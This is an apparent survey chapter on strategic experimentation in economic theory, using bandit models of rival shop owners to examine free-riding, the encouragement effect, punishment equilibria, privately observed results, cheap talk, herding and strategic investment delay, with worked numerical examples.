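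Player 1 has been bearing the losses from the trials, so at 0.436 she expects to earn only 0.055 more than the safe payoff. If player 2 is already exploring, she would gain 0.055 and lose 0.127 by exploring too. So she leaves the exploring to him just above 0.436 and joins in again only above 0.458.

If no orders arrive, the belief falls through these ranges over time. Starting at 1/2, both owners explore until the belief reaches 0.458. Player 2 then explores alone until it reaches 0.436, and player 1 explores alone from 0.436 down to 1/3.

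The swap is why the players can't all use simple cut-offs. The earlier example ruled out a shared cut-off. Different cut-offs don't work either, because one player would do all the exploring over the range where only one explores. Near the top of that range, the other player, having avoided the cost of exploring, would be keener to explore, and the first would then want to stop. In the equilibrium just described, player 2 uses a cut-off at 0.436, but player 1 explores, pauses and explores again.

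With more players, exploration changes hands more times. In the most unequal equilibrium with three players, one explores alone at low beliefs, exactly two explore at higher beliefs, and all three explore at still higher ones. The range in which two explore is divided into four parts, and the pair changes from each part to the next.

### Does it matter who does the work?

Two owners who take turns fairly would swap more often than this, and Cripps and colleagues show that the total payoff is then higher. The amount of exploration stays the same, but the owners complete it faster. When one owner does most of the exploring, her expected payoff is low, and she is slow to join in at beliefs where two explorers would be better than one. Sharing the exploration more evenly raises the lower of the two payoffs, so both owners are willing to explore at beliefs where only one did before.

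In the two-shop example this effect is small. With the single swap, the average payoff from p = 1/2 is 1.167. With even sharing, which the owners can approach by swapping very often, both keep exploring until the belief falls to about 0.449 instead of 0.458, and the average payoff rises to 1.168. The symmetric equilibrium yields 1.147, so most of the improvement comes from having one owner at a time explore at full effort, no matter how unfairly they divide the task.

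Even the player with the worse role loses little compared with the symmetric equilibrium. At a belief of 0.4, player 1 expects 1.025 as the only explorer left, while player 2 expects 1.088. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both hold back to avoid being the one who explores, each would expect 1.027, which is 0.002 more than player 1 expects from exploring alone. If the players swapped roles frequently, each could expect about 1.056.

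Each owner prefers the equilibrium in which the other explores last, and the theory does not explain how they would agree on who goes first. The same difficulty arises in the game with alternating moves. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, find a continuum of equilibrium payoffs in that game when results are public. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, saw both lone pioneers and frequent changes of arm in a laboratory version of the game.

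### Turns that never run out

The argument for stopping at 1/3 assumes that some player is the last to explore. Cripps and colleagues found that players can avoid this if they swap roles infinitely often within a finite time. Each turn is shorter than the one before, and no player has a last turn. Exploration can then continue until the belief falls to any level above the planner's cut-off. With two shops, that level can be anywhere between 1/4 and 1/3.

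A player who begins such a turn expects exactly the safe payoff, so she would do no better by giving up. Her own trials lose money on average, but they lower the belief to the point where her rival takes over, and she then learns from his trials without running her own. If she skipped her turn, the belief would not change and his turn would never come, so she has a reason to do her share without any explicit threat.

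How quickly the turns must shrink depends on the belief at which exploration should end. In the example, for two owners to stop at 0.3, each turn near the end must be about a third as long as the previous one. For them to stop at 0.26, close to the planner's 1/4, each must be about 85% as long. The amount of exploration can therefore come arbitrarily close to the efficient level, but exploration remains slower than is efficient because only one shop explores at a time at these beliefs, while the planner would use both.

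Hörner and colleagues describe these equilibria as quirks of continuous time, with no counterpart when players make decisions at regular intervals, however short. Each trial then has a minimum length, so a failed trial lowers the belief by at least a certain amount, and only finitely many can occur before the belief is too low for anyone to explore. One of them has to be the last, so the argument for stopping at the lone cut-off applies again.

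Hörner and colleagues also allowed the owners to react to one another's past behaviour, for instance by punishing anyone who shirks. When one success is conclusive and decisions are frequent, even the best of these equilibria stop at the lone owner's cut-off, though all the owners can explore at full effort until then. The third row of the table therefore shows the most that the owners can achieve in any equilibrium of this kind. They no longer explore too slowly, but they still stop too early.

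### What is left of the index

Except in the equilibria with infinitely many swaps, exploration in this model ends at the belief where the Gittins index of the new product falls to the safe payoff. That belief depends only on s, g and m, not on how many shops there are or how they divide the exploration.

The index is much less informative about what happens earlier. At p = 0.4 it is 1.14, above the safe payoff of 1, so a lone owner would explore at full effort. With two owners at the same belief, the index is still 1.14, but player 1 may be exploring alone, player 2 may be exploring alone, or both may be giving the new product a seventh of their space.

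When players differ, comparing their indices shows who will explore last, which removes some of this ambiguity. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) gave one of two players a higher success rate on a good arm. This stronger player has the lower lone cut-off, and exploration ends there in every Markov perfect equilibrium. She always explores last, because by then the weaker player's index has already dropped below the safe payoff.

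If the players' success rates differ enough, an equilibrium exists in which both use simple cut-offs. The stronger player gains too little from free-riding on the weaker one to pause and let him take over. In one of Das and colleagues' examples, a success rate 10% lower is enough. The weaker player quits when the belief falls to 0.49 and the stronger at 0.35, whereas a planner would have them continue until 0.41 and 0.29. Whenever this equilibrium exists, it gives the players a higher total payoff than any other Markov perfect equilibrium. Swapping roles more often helps identical players but does not always help unequal ones.

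Players may also differ in the safe payoff they give up by exploring. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options*, found that simple cut-offs again form an equilibrium if and only if the two safe payoffs are far enough apart, and that the player with the better safe option then explores less. They suggest this is one reason technological innovations often come from start-ups.

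## When does free-riding weaken or disappear?

In Cripps, Keller and Rady's model, a single order proves that the product is good. Most evidence is weaker, since a bad product sometimes sells and a good one has slow weeks. One owner's results can then make her rivals more optimistic while leaving everyone with more to learn, which gives her an extra reason to explore.

### The encouragement effect

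Bolton and Harris found this extra reason in a model where the risky arm pays a continuous income that fluctuates around an unknown average, as a shop's daily takings might. The fluctuations follow Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of continuous noise, so the shared belief moves up and down in tiny steps. When the belief has fallen so far that everyone is about to give up, one owner might still keep the product on her shelves. A few good days may then raise the belief enough for her rivals to try the product again, and she can learn from their trials too. Bolton and Harris called this the *encouragement effect*, in which players explore more now to bring forward others' later exploration.

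Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, point out that the encouragement effect arises only if a player's exploration makes others more likely to explore later, and if what they do then is useful to her. When one success is conclusive, only an order can bring the others back after they have given up. But the order also proves that the product is good, so the owner who received it has nothing left to learn from them. She therefore gives up at the same point as a lone owner would.

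Keller and Rady changed one assumption by letting bad arms succeed too, though less often than good ones. Suppose a good product gets one order per unit of time on average and a bad one gets 0.2. Each order earns 1.5, the established product earns 1 per unit of time, the discount rate r is 1, and there are five shops. These numbers come from an example in Hörner, Klein and Rady. An order now makes the odds that the product is good five times higher, which is strong evidence but not proof.

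A lone owner would stop exploring at a belief of 0.455. At that belief, exploring costs her 0.154 per unit of time, and orders arrive at an expected rate of 0.564. An order would raise her belief to 0.807 and her average payoff from 1 to 1.273, so her expected gain is 0.564 × 0.273 = 0.154 per unit of time, and she just breaks even. If she has four rivals, the same order leads all five shops to explore, and together they learn much faster than she could alone whether the order was a fluke. In the symmetric equilibrium, this raises her payoff after the order to about 1.290, which makes exploring at a belief of 0.455 worthwhile.

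Keller and Rady's general proof uses the same argument. All exploration could stop at the lone cut-off only if a success there were worth no more to a player with rivals than to a player without any. It is worth more, so in every Markov perfect equilibrium somebody explores below the cut-off. Bolton and Harris had shown this only for the symmetric equilibrium of their model.

But the effect can be very small. In the five-shop example, exploration in the symmetric equilibrium ends at 0.450 instead of 0.455, while a planner would continue to 0.270. Adding players strengthens both the encouragement effect and the incentive to free-ride, and every Markov perfect equilibrium remains inefficient.

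Encouragement also makes it easier to take turns. With inconclusive successes, Keller and Rady construct equilibria in which all the players do better than in the symmetric equilibrium, provided they swap roles often enough. Even the last player to explore gains, whereas she loses slightly when successes are conclusive and the number of turns is finite. Shirking is less tempting when players take turns, because a player who skips her turn delays her rival's. In the symmetric equilibrium, a player who shirks slows the fall in the belief, and her rivals partly make up for her because they explore more at higher beliefs.

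### Players who do not discount

Encouragement works by bringing information forward, so it should vanish if players don't care when information arrives. Keller and Rady confirmed this in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*. Without discounting, total payoffs would be infinite, so each player minimises her total expected shortfall from what she would earn if she knew the risky arm's quality. Even this shortfall could be infinite if learning slowed to a halt, so the players also receive a free background signal, such as published reviews, that is as informative as a fraction k₀ of one player's full-time exploration.

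The symmetric equilibrium then has a simple formula. For the original shop, where a bad product never sells, it depends on the ratio

I(p) = p(g − s) / (s − gp),

which compares the expected gain from knowing the truth with the current cost of exploring. (If gp is at least s, exploring costs nothing and everyone does it.) An owner stops if I is at most k₀ and explores at full effort if I is at least k₀ + N − 1. In between, she devotes a share (I − k₀)/(N − 1) of her effort to the new product. The same rule holds whether news comes as occasional orders or as continuous noise.

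With s = 1, g = 2 and k₀ = 0.2, exploration stops at a belief of 1/7, however many shops there are. At a belief of 0.4, two owners would both explore at full effort, but ten would each devote only 20% of their effort to the product. Under the same criterion, a planner with ten shops would explore at full effort until the belief fell to about 0.02. So extreme patience makes everyone explore for longer, as it would for a lone owner, but doesn't stop free-riding. Owners even free-ride on the background signal, exploring less the more informative it is.

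### When a rival's failure is good news

So far, all players have had the same risky arm, so a failure discouraged everyone. *Negatively Correlated Bandits* (Klein and Rady, 2010) studies two players who know that exactly one of them has a good arm. In one example, one drug company believes that a virus causes a disease, while another suspects a bacterium. Each player can test only one hypothesis, and a single success proves that an arm is good.

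Let p be the probability that player 1's arm is good, so that player 2's is good with probability 1 − p. If only player 1 explores and has no success, p falls and player 2 becomes more hopeful. If both explore without success, the two failures cancel out and p doesn't change.

Players have less incentive to free-ride when their arms are opposite than when they are identical. With identical arms, a player who grows more optimistic also expects her rival to explore more, so she may prefer to watch. With opposite arms, she expects her rival to explore less, so she has less to gain by waiting. An equilibrium in which both players use simple cut-offs therefore always exists with opposite arms, but never with identical ones.

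If player 2 isn't exploring, player 1 uses the same cut-off as a lone explorer, because she faces the same problem. If he is exploring, her best choice is the myopic one. When both explore, the belief stays the same until a success resolves the uncertainty, so she can't gain by learning gradually and changing course.

The outcome depends on how much better a good arm is than the safe one. The table shows the values of p at which the planner and the players in a cut-off equilibrium would act as described, with s = 1 and m = r/λ = 1.

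| Payoff g of a good arm | Lone cut-off | Planner | Cut-off equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.556 | Nobody explores from 0.444 to 0.556 | The same |
| 1.7 | 0.417 | Both explore from 0.455 to 0.545 | Both explore only at one belief, which may lie anywhere from 0.417 to 0.583 |
| 3 | 0.200 | Both explore from 0.286 to 0.714 | Both explore from 0.333 to 0.667 |

When g is 1.4, the equilibrium matches the planner's solution. Only one player at a time is optimistic enough to explore, and if she fails, she stops before her rival becomes optimistic enough to start. The players may then never find out whose arm is good, but the planner would accept this because they would expect to lose more by exploring further than they would gain.

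When the lone cut-off is below 1/2, learning is complete, meaning that the players eventually discover the truth with certainty. This happens whenever g/s exceeds (2m + 1)/(m + 1), which is 1.5 here. The probabilities that the two players assign to their own arms being good always add up to 1, so at least one player is above the cut-off and willing to explore alone, and free-riding can delay the discovery but not prevent it.

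Free-riding need not even cause delay. With g = 1.7 and a starting belief of 0.7, the planner would have player 1 explore alone until p falls to 0.545 and then have both explore until one succeeds. The equilibrium in which both players switch at 0.545 does the same. For m = 1, there is an efficient equilibrium for each starting belief as long as g/s is at most about 1.78. With a higher ratio, a player sometimes starts exploring too late. At g = 3, for example, player 2 should start when p falls to 0.714 but waits until 0.667. Klein and Rady prove that for each starting belief there is an equilibrium in which the expected time to discovery is less than a third longer than the planner's. In their numerical calculations, the players could always obtain more than 86% of the planner's gain over the safe payoff.

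Klein and Rady suggest that an adversarial setup may therefore suit medical research or the courts, where finding the truth matters greatly. But their players don't compete for a prize, and when one succeeds, the other loses only the hope that his own arm is good. Complete learning is also guaranteed only if one of the two arms must be good. If both may be bad, each player's failure makes the other more hopeful about his own arm but also makes it more likely that neither will succeed, so the players may stop exploring without finding the answer. Even then, Klein and Rady find equilibria in which this happens no more often than it would under the planner.

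### Punishing a player who stops

All these results concern Markov strategies, so the other players can't punish an owner for having shirked. Hörner and colleagues argue that much of the inefficiency comes from this restriction. They study a game in which players have identical arms and can punish one another. If payoffs contain informative continuous noise, as in Bolton and Harris's model, the best equilibria approach the planner's solution as the intervals between decisions shrink.

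In these equilibria, everyone explores at full effort until the belief falls almost to the planner's cut-off. If one player stops early, all of them switch to the safe arm in the next period. They explore again only if the belief becomes very high or a shared random draw triggers a restart.

An owner may be tempted to stop exploring when the belief is between the planner's cut-off and the lone owner's. If she stops and the others carry out the threat, no owner will want to explore by herself, because a lone owner would already have quit at this belief. Her stopping would therefore end exploration in every shop, so she has to weigh the cost of her own trial against the benefit of everyone's trials, as the planner does.

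For this to work, the threat must still be credible after good news, and good news must be likely enough for the threat to matter. Continuous noise satisfies both conditions. Over an interval of length Δ, an owner who shirks saves an amount proportional to Δ, while the belief typically moves up or down by an amount proportional to √Δ. If Δ is 1/10,000, then √Δ is 1/100. So even when the belief is just above the point where exploration ends, it has a good chance of rising to where further exploration is valuable, and an owner who shirks loses that value. For short enough intervals, this loss exceeds the saving. The rise is also small enough to leave the belief below the lone cut-off, so the others are still willing to punish her.

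When one success is conclusive, players can't punish someone for shirking on the last trial. If the trial succeeds, everyone adopts the product forever, regardless of who shirked. If it fails, everyone was going to stop anyway. So even in the best equilibria with punishments, experimentation ends at the cut-off at which a lone player would stop.

Occasional, inconclusive orders fall between these cases. The table shows the average payoffs per shop for the earlier example of five shops, where an order multiplies the odds by five. We calculated these payoffs from the published formulas, starting at p = 1/2.

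| Arrangement | Exploration ends at | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Lone owner | 0.455 | 1.008 |
| Symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium | 0.450 | 1.011 |
| Best equilibrium with punishments | 0.399 | 1.059 |
| Planner | 0.270 | 1.080 |

With punishments, the owners get about 70% of what they could gain from sharing information, compared with less than 5% in the symmetric Markov equilibrium. They can't get all of it because an order at the planner's cut-off would raise the belief to 0.649. Even a lone owner would explore at that belief, so the others could no longer make a shirker stop.

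This problem disappears when each order is weaker evidence that the product is good. Suppose a good product brings in two orders per unit of time and a bad one 1.6, each worth 0.55. The planner's cut-off is then 0.438, and an order at that point raises the belief only to 0.494, just below the lone cut-off of 0.502. The threat therefore holds, and the best equilibrium approaches full efficiency. Free-riding is harder to overcome when each result reveals more about the product, and hardest when a single result is conclusive.

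A contract may reduce free-riding in the hardest case, where punishment fails. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) shows that when researchers don't know whether a breakthrough is possible, contracts can restore efficiency if their terms can depend on who makes it. Competing sellers may have no one to write and enforce such a contract.

### How much weight can the efficient equilibria bear?

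These equilibria require much coordination. The players must agree on when to stop, notice every deviation, and all abandon a promising product because one of them did. They also need a random signal, visible to everyone, to coordinate when they resume. Hörner and colleagues reply that exploring down to a common threshold is simpler than the elaborate role-switching in many Markov equilibria, though laboratory subjects seem to prefer taking turns.

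The results also hold only in the limit of very frequent decisions. If an owner can change her stock only once a month, the belief may change a lot before anyone can react, and a month of good sales may have the same effect as a large jump. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of dividing time into periods might give different answers.

Klein and Rady defend the Markov restriction because it keeps attention on the trade-off between exploring and watching others explore, and avoids the technical difficulties of history-dependent strategies in continuous time. Dropping the restriction adds bad equilibria as well as good ones. In the worst equilibrium that Hörner and colleagues find, players earn on average only what they would have earned alone, which is less than they earn in the symmetric Markov equilibrium. Their theorem therefore shows that rivals can overcome free-riding when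 evidence arrives gradually, but not how likely they are to do so.

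## What changes when rivals see choices but not results?

So far, each owner has known exactly how the new product was selling across the street. In practice, she may see only whether her rival still stocks it. If he takes it off the shelf, she learns that it never sold there, because a single order would have proved it good and he would have kept it. If he keeps it, she can't tell whether he has had an order or is still hoping for one.

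Renault and colleagues study this problem in the game where two owners take turns, hiding each owner's results from the other. As before, a trial costs 1, a good product brings in 4 half the time, and δ is 0.9. The lone owner's cut-off is then 0.154 and the planner's is 0.089. One owner's sales don't reduce the other's, so an owner who has had an order keeps the product regardless of what her rival believes.

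An owner who has had only failures faces a harder problem, because what she can infer from her rival's choices depends on what he would have done after a failure. That depends on how he interpreted her earlier choices, and so on. Renault and colleagues think they probably can't describe all the equilibria, so they look for bounds on the number of trials.

### Pretending to have succeeded

Suppose player 1 tries the product and sells nothing. Player 2 hasn't tried it yet and expects her to drop it if it failed. If she keeps it for another period, he will conclude that it sold and stock it himself. She can then drop it and watch him. Once she drops it, he will realise that her trials failed, so he will keep the product only if his own trial succeeded. By running one more trial herself, she therefore learns the results of two, hers and his.

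At belief p, she breaks even on this bluff when

0.1 × (2p − 1) + 0.9 × p/2 + 0.81 × p/4 = 0.

The first two terms are the lone owner's break-even condition. The third is the value of her rival's trial, which succeeds when hers has failed with probability p/4. She learns of his success a period later than she would learn of her own, because she has to wait for him to stock the product again. The solution is p = 0.117, which Renault and colleagues call the encouragement cut-off. For a cost c, an average profit g from a good arm and a success probability q when the arm is good, it is

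c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + g(1 − δ + qδ(1 + δ − qδ))].

When rivals see choices but not results, an owner can bring them back to experimenting by hiding a failure, whereas Bolton and Harris's encouragement effect relied on real good news.

If the owners start at 0.2, player 1's belief after one failure is 0.111, just too low for a bluff to be worthwhile. Renault and colleagues find that an equilibrium then exists in which the owners make a single trial, as they would with public results. If they start at 0.25, her belief after a failure is 0.143, and a successful bluff gains her about 0.022. Player 2 therefore can't count on her to drop the product after a failure. But if he expects her to keep it regardless, he learns nothing from seeing it on her shelf and doesn't respond. She then has no reason to make the extra trial, because 0.143 is below the lone cut-off.

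In equilibrium, the players must randomise, so that player 2 is sometimes fooled and player 1 sometimes gives up. Renault and colleagues sketch such an equilibrium for patient players. If the product is bad, the players make one, two or three trials. They would make one if results were public, and a planner would want two.

### Limits on the number of trials

Renault and colleagues prove that when a product is bad, the owners in every Nash equilibrium with hidden results make at least as many trials as they would with public results, and that they eventually stop. The proof excludes starting beliefs from which a run of failures leads exactly to the lone cut-off. An owner who can't see her rival's failures is never more pessimistic than she would be if she could see them. So if exploration stopped too early, her belief would still be above the lone cut-off, and she would do better to continue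 by herself.

The owners can encourage each other to keep exploring, because each may take the other's persistence as a sign of success and blame her own failures on bad luck. This cannot go on forever if they keep dropping the product and picking it up again. Each time one of them drops it, the other learns that all his trials so far have failed. After enough trials, this lowers her belief below 0.091, where nobody explores whatever the other does.

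The other possibility is that both keep the product indefinitely. Each then becomes nearly certain that her rival will keep it whatever his results, so she learns almost nothing from seeing it on his shelf. Meanwhile, her own failures accumulate until she drops the product.

Renault and colleagues use a stricter notion of equilibrium to get an upper limit and a better lower limit. In a *sequential equilibrium*, players must respond optimally after any sequence of choices, even one that should never occur, and their beliefs must be consistent with the strategies. Renault and colleagues also require beliefs to be "reasonable". An owner who sees her rival drop the product must conclude that all his trials failed. If he picks it up again on his next turn, she must treat this as a new trial, not as a sign of an earlier success.

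Let N be the number of trials a planner would make of a bad product. If the starting belief is above the lone cut-off, then in every reasonable equilibrium without randomisation the owners together make between N − 2 and 2N trials.

The lower limit holds because exploration can't end while the belief is above the encouragement cut-off, since someone would still gain by bluffing. That cut-off is always higher than the planner's, but two more failures are enough to take the belief from the encouragement cut-off to below the planner's. The two cut-offs are close because they come from similar calculations. The planner compares the cost of one trial with its benefit to two owners, while a bluffing owner compares the cost of one trial with the benefit of two trials to herself.

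The upper limit holds because nobody explores below the encouragement cut-off. Each owner counts at least her own failures, so she reaches that cut-off after at most N of them, and the two together make at most 2N trials. Renault and colleagues construct equilibria with arbitrarily close to 2N trials, in which the owners explore side by side and learn of each other's failures only at the end. Without the restriction to reasonable beliefs, Renault and colleagues find Nash equilibria with about 2.3 times the planner's number of trials.

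A shortfall of two trials matters little if the planner wants fifty, but if the planner wants two, these limits allow anything from zero to four. The result for all Nash equilibria raises the minimum to one, and the numbers from the example narrow the range further. Starting from 0.2, a single failure takes an owner below the encouragement cut-off, so she makes at most one trial and the two owners together make one or two. The equilibrium with one trial therefore has less exploration than the planner wants. The 2025 version of the paper describes exploration in these equilibria as at least socially optimal, while the 2026 version describes it more accurately as never significantly below that level.

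A larger total doesn't mean that each owner explores more than she would alone. Narayanan (2022), in *Social learning via actions in bandit environments*, studies equilibria in which each player starts with the risky arm and quits at a set date if she has had only failures. Anyone who continues past her date convinces the others that the arm is good. If all players start with the same belief, none explores longer than she would alone. If their starting beliefs differ, a player may explore longer than she would alone to keep a more optimistic rival from giving up too soon.

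A more serious limitation is that equilibria without randomisation often don't exist. Renault and colleagues find that when players are very patient, none exist for starting beliefs in a range near the lone cut-off, unless a trial of a good arm is almost certain to succeed. The limits of N − 2 and 2N don't apply where there is no such equilibrium.

### Letting the owners talk

The owners in this model can communicate only through what they stock. Renault and colleagues use discrete time so that each choice commits an owner for a whole period. In continuous time, an owner could take the product off the shelf and instantly put it back, sending her rival coded messages at no cost.

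In the model of Heidhues and colleagues, both players choose at the same time, and before each choice they can openly exchange *cheap talk*, meaning messages that nobody can verify and that don't directly affect payoffs. An owner who has had an order has no reason to hide it, because she already knows that the product is good. If an owner who hasn't had one falsely claimed a success, her rival would stock the product forever, whatever happened in his own shop, and she would learn nothing from watching him. Truthful reports are therefore credible, and the players can reproduce any equilibrium of the game in which results are public.

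Rivals can often do better by delaying their reports. Suppose our two owners choose at the same time and start at a belief of 0.9. With public results, they would make six or at most seven trials of a bad product. A planner who had to give both the same instructions would have each make four, or eight in total. If results were public, the shared belief after three rounds of failures would be 0.123, and neither owner would want to pay for a fourth trial. But an owner who knows only about her own three failures has a belief of 0.53. At that belief she expects the trial to make money immediately, so she has no reason to leave it to her rival. After the fourth round both report, and they drop the product unless one of them has had an order.

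With these numbers, the plan works for any starting belief of at least 8/9. In general, the players must start out optimistic enough that their own failures alone don't push their belief below the myopic cut-off (1/2 here) before the planner would stop. The published version by Heidhues and colleagues also requires that the chance of success in each period is not too high, and shows that yes-or-no messages are enough.

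The players could replace the single report with one round in which each uses the risky arm only if she has had a success. But talk also helps if someone stops exploring early, because the players can then exchange reports and continue as they would with public results. This leaves the player who stopped no better off.

### Which beliefs are plausible?

Heidhues and colleagues can also support the efficient plan from lower starting beliefs, using a stranger threat. If an owner pauses after the first period, her rival concludes that she has already had an order and paused out of carelessness. He then stocks the product forever, so she learns nothing from him. This threat supports the efficient plan from any starting belief above the planner's cut-off, provided the periods are short enough. With the delayed reports described above, the owners must start out optimistic even if the periods are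 short.

Renault and colleagues object that an owner who knew the product was good would never take it off the shelf, so her rival shouldn't treat her pause as evidence of success. Heidhues and colleagues concede that these beliefs may not be fully convincing, so they also analyse the version with delayed reports, in which a pause counts as a sign of failure.

But the objection also applies to that version. Once an owner has announced a success, her rival keeps believing her even if she then drops the product. If he instead drew the inference that Renault and colleagues require, she could falsely claim a success, leave the product off her shelf and let him try it. He would recognise the lie in the next period, but his next choice would show her whether his trial had worked. Lying would get her a free trial, so truthful reports would no longer be credible.

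The objection is persuasive when messages can't be verified, but it is much weaker if owners can prove their successes, for instance by showing receipts. Nobody could then invent an order, and Heidhues and colleagues find that their equilibria still hold. Renault and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case, because the owners in their model can't communicate. Neither paper settles what happens when patient owners exchange unverifiable reports and draw only reasonable inferences from what they see.

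### Are the owners better off?

Even if secrecy increases exploration, it may not raise the owners' payoffs. The table compares payoffs in three versions of the game, all with alternating moves and no talk. We calculated them from Renault and colleagues' formulas, discounting player 2's payoffs by half a period as before. The public column shows the best equilibrium for the two owners together, and the hidden column shows one reasonable equilibrium without randomisation.

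| δ and starting belief | Trials of a bad product (public / hidden / planner) | Total payoff (public / hidden / planner) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.20 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 0.125 / 0.115 / 0.146 |
| 0.8 and 0.34 | 1 / 2 / 2 | 0.224 / 0.252 / 0.265 |
| 0.5 and 0.46 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 0.238 / 0.197 / 0.238 |

In the first row, hiding the results only causes delay. Player 1 makes the single trial in both cases, but when results are hidden, player 2 has to wait a period to see whether player 1 keeps the product.

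In the second row, hiding results helps. If player 2 could see that player 1's trial had failed, his belief would drop to 0.205 and he would give up. Because he can't see it, his belief is still 0.34 when his turn comes. Trying the product immediately is then worth 0.140 to him, compared with 0.136 for waiting to see what she does next, so he makes the second trial that the planner wants. The total is still below the planner's because player 1 learns of his success a period late.

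The owners in the third row are so impatient that the planner would stop after one failure. Player 2 doesn't know about the first failure, so he makes a second trial anyway, and the total payoff is 17% lower than with public results.

The public column assumes the owners have agreed that player 1 will try first. If they instead play the symmetric equilibrium, which involves delays, their total payoff is 0.152 in the second row and 0.181 in the third. Hiding results gives a higher total payoff in both rows because each owner tries the product on her first turn, although it leads to one trial too many in the third row.

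## When do rivals wait for one another or copy one another?

Suppose a shop owner has not stocked a new product. She may be free-riding, because nobody knows yet whether the product is good and she would rather let other shops pay to find out. She may also be waiting to see what other owners decide, because they may already know something about the product, perhaps from talking to customers. Or she may be *herding*, which means copying others' choices while setting aside one's own information. In that case she has some evidence that the product is good, but ignores it because the owners before her turned the product down.

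Free-riding, strategic delay and herding waste information in different ways, though they look the same from outside. With free-riding, rivals run too few trials. With strategic delay, the information already exists but comes out late, or never comes out if everyone gives up without acting. Herding can happen even if nobody waits, because people who copy others don't reveal what they know.

### How a herd forms

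Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone initially thinks there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private signal, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's, so she goes by the initial 51% and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 end up at A, although their signals together make it almost certain that B is better.

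Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such herds are wrong. Suppose shop owners decide in turn whether to stock a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and sees the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them. An owner who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

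The first owner follows her signal. The second makes the same choice if his signal agrees with it, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two make the same choice, the third copies them whatever her own signal, because their choices are stronger evidence than one signal. Everyone after her copies them too. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an *informational cascade*. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the third owner follows her own signal, as the first did.

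If the product is good, the first two owners both stock it with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and both reject it with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. They disagree with probability 0.21, in which case the process starts again. The herd ends on the wrong choice with probability 0.195/0.79, or about 25%. An owner who relied only on her own signal would be wrong 30% of the time, so seeing her predecessors' choices improves her chances only slightly, however many there are.

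The coin toss accounts for some of these errors. If owners followed their own signals when the evidence was balanced, the herd would be wrong about 16% of the time. Small differences in the accuracy of the first owner's signal also matter. If her signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, they all copy her and are right 71% of the time. If hers is right only 69% of the time, the second owner follows his own signal, which gives later owners more information, and we calculate that the herd is then right about 80% of the time.

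Later owners would also do better if the early ones couldn't see one another's choices. If the first eleven decided independently and their choices then became public, the majority would be right 92% of the time. Banerjee found that people who don't yet know their place in the queue may all agree to a rule that hides early choices in this way.

A cascade is fragile because it is based on very little information, however many people have joined it. Even a public report slightly less reliable than one owner's signal can make the next owner use her own signal instead of copying. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when signals are right 75% of the time, a herd of 1,000 makes the correct choice 81% of the time. With an average of ten public signals along the way, the figure rises to 98%.

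### Why this is not yet a bandit problem

People in these models choose once, and their signals are free. They have no reason to explore, because they have no later choice in which to use what they learn. They also can't wait, because the order of moves is fixed.

In a bandit problem, by contrast, an owner who follows the herd onto the risky arm and stocks a bad product sees that it doesn't sell, and can drop it. But if the herd wrongly rejects a good product and stays on the safe arm, nobody tests the product, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. Long-lived explorers are therefore more likely to get stuck by wrongly rejecting a good product than by wrongly accepting a bad one.

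Bikhchandani and colleagues also considered what would happen if people could choose when to decide. Everyone would want someone else to go first, though the best-informed person would lose least by going first.

### Waiting to see who invests

In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994), only players who receive an investment opportunity can invest, and they choose when to do so. More players receive an opportunity when the market is good, but nobody else knows that a player has one until she invests. Her investment is therefore good news about the market, although it doesn't affect anyone else's payoff.

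Two owners face a market that is equally likely to be good or bad. A supplier makes each of them an offer with probability 0.7 if the market is good and 0.3 if it is bad. Investing costs 0.6 and returns 1 in a good market and nothing in a bad one. An owner with an offer believes the market is good with probability 0.7, so investing now is worth 0.1 to her. She also believes there is a 0.58 probability that the other owner has an offer. If she knew that he did, her probability of a good market would rise to 0.845 and investing would be worth 0.245.

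Let δ be 0.9. If he always invested as soon as he had an offer, she would prefer to wait, because waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.58 × 0.245 = 0.128. As in the game where two owners took turns, they must randomise in the symmetric equilibrium. Each invests immediately with a probability x that makes waiting worth exactly 0.1:

0.1 = 0.9 × 0.142x,

where 0.142 is 0.58 × 0.245. This gives x = 0.78. If an owner waits and sees no investment, her belief drops to 0.58. Investing would then lose money on average, so she gives up for good.

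The loss does not disappear when owners can react to each other more quickly, because waiting then costs less and more of them wait.

| δ per period | Chance that an owner with an offer invests at once | Chance that both give up if both have offers | Expected payoff with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 78% | 5% | 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 71% | 8% | 0.100 |

Chamley and Gale show that an owner's payoff is always what she would get if she could never see anyone else's decision. In the first period, owners either all invest or are indifferent between investing and waiting, so the loss from delay cancels everything they could have gained from watching one another.

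Extra players don't help either, because they mostly add to the number who wait. In the example, suppose the market is good, very many owners share it, and δ is 0.9. On average only about one owner invests in the first period, and with probability 39% nobody does and they all give up. If some do invest, their choices may eventually reveal that the market is good, and everyone still waiting then invests at once.

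As δ approaches 1, hardly anyone invests in a bad market. But an owner with an offer still expects to earn only 0.1. She thinks the market is good with probability 0.7, and investing in a good market earns 0.4, so a good market attracts investment only 0.1/(0.7 × 0.4), or about 36%, of the time. The other 64% of the time, owners abandon a good market that they would have recognised as good if they had pooled their information.

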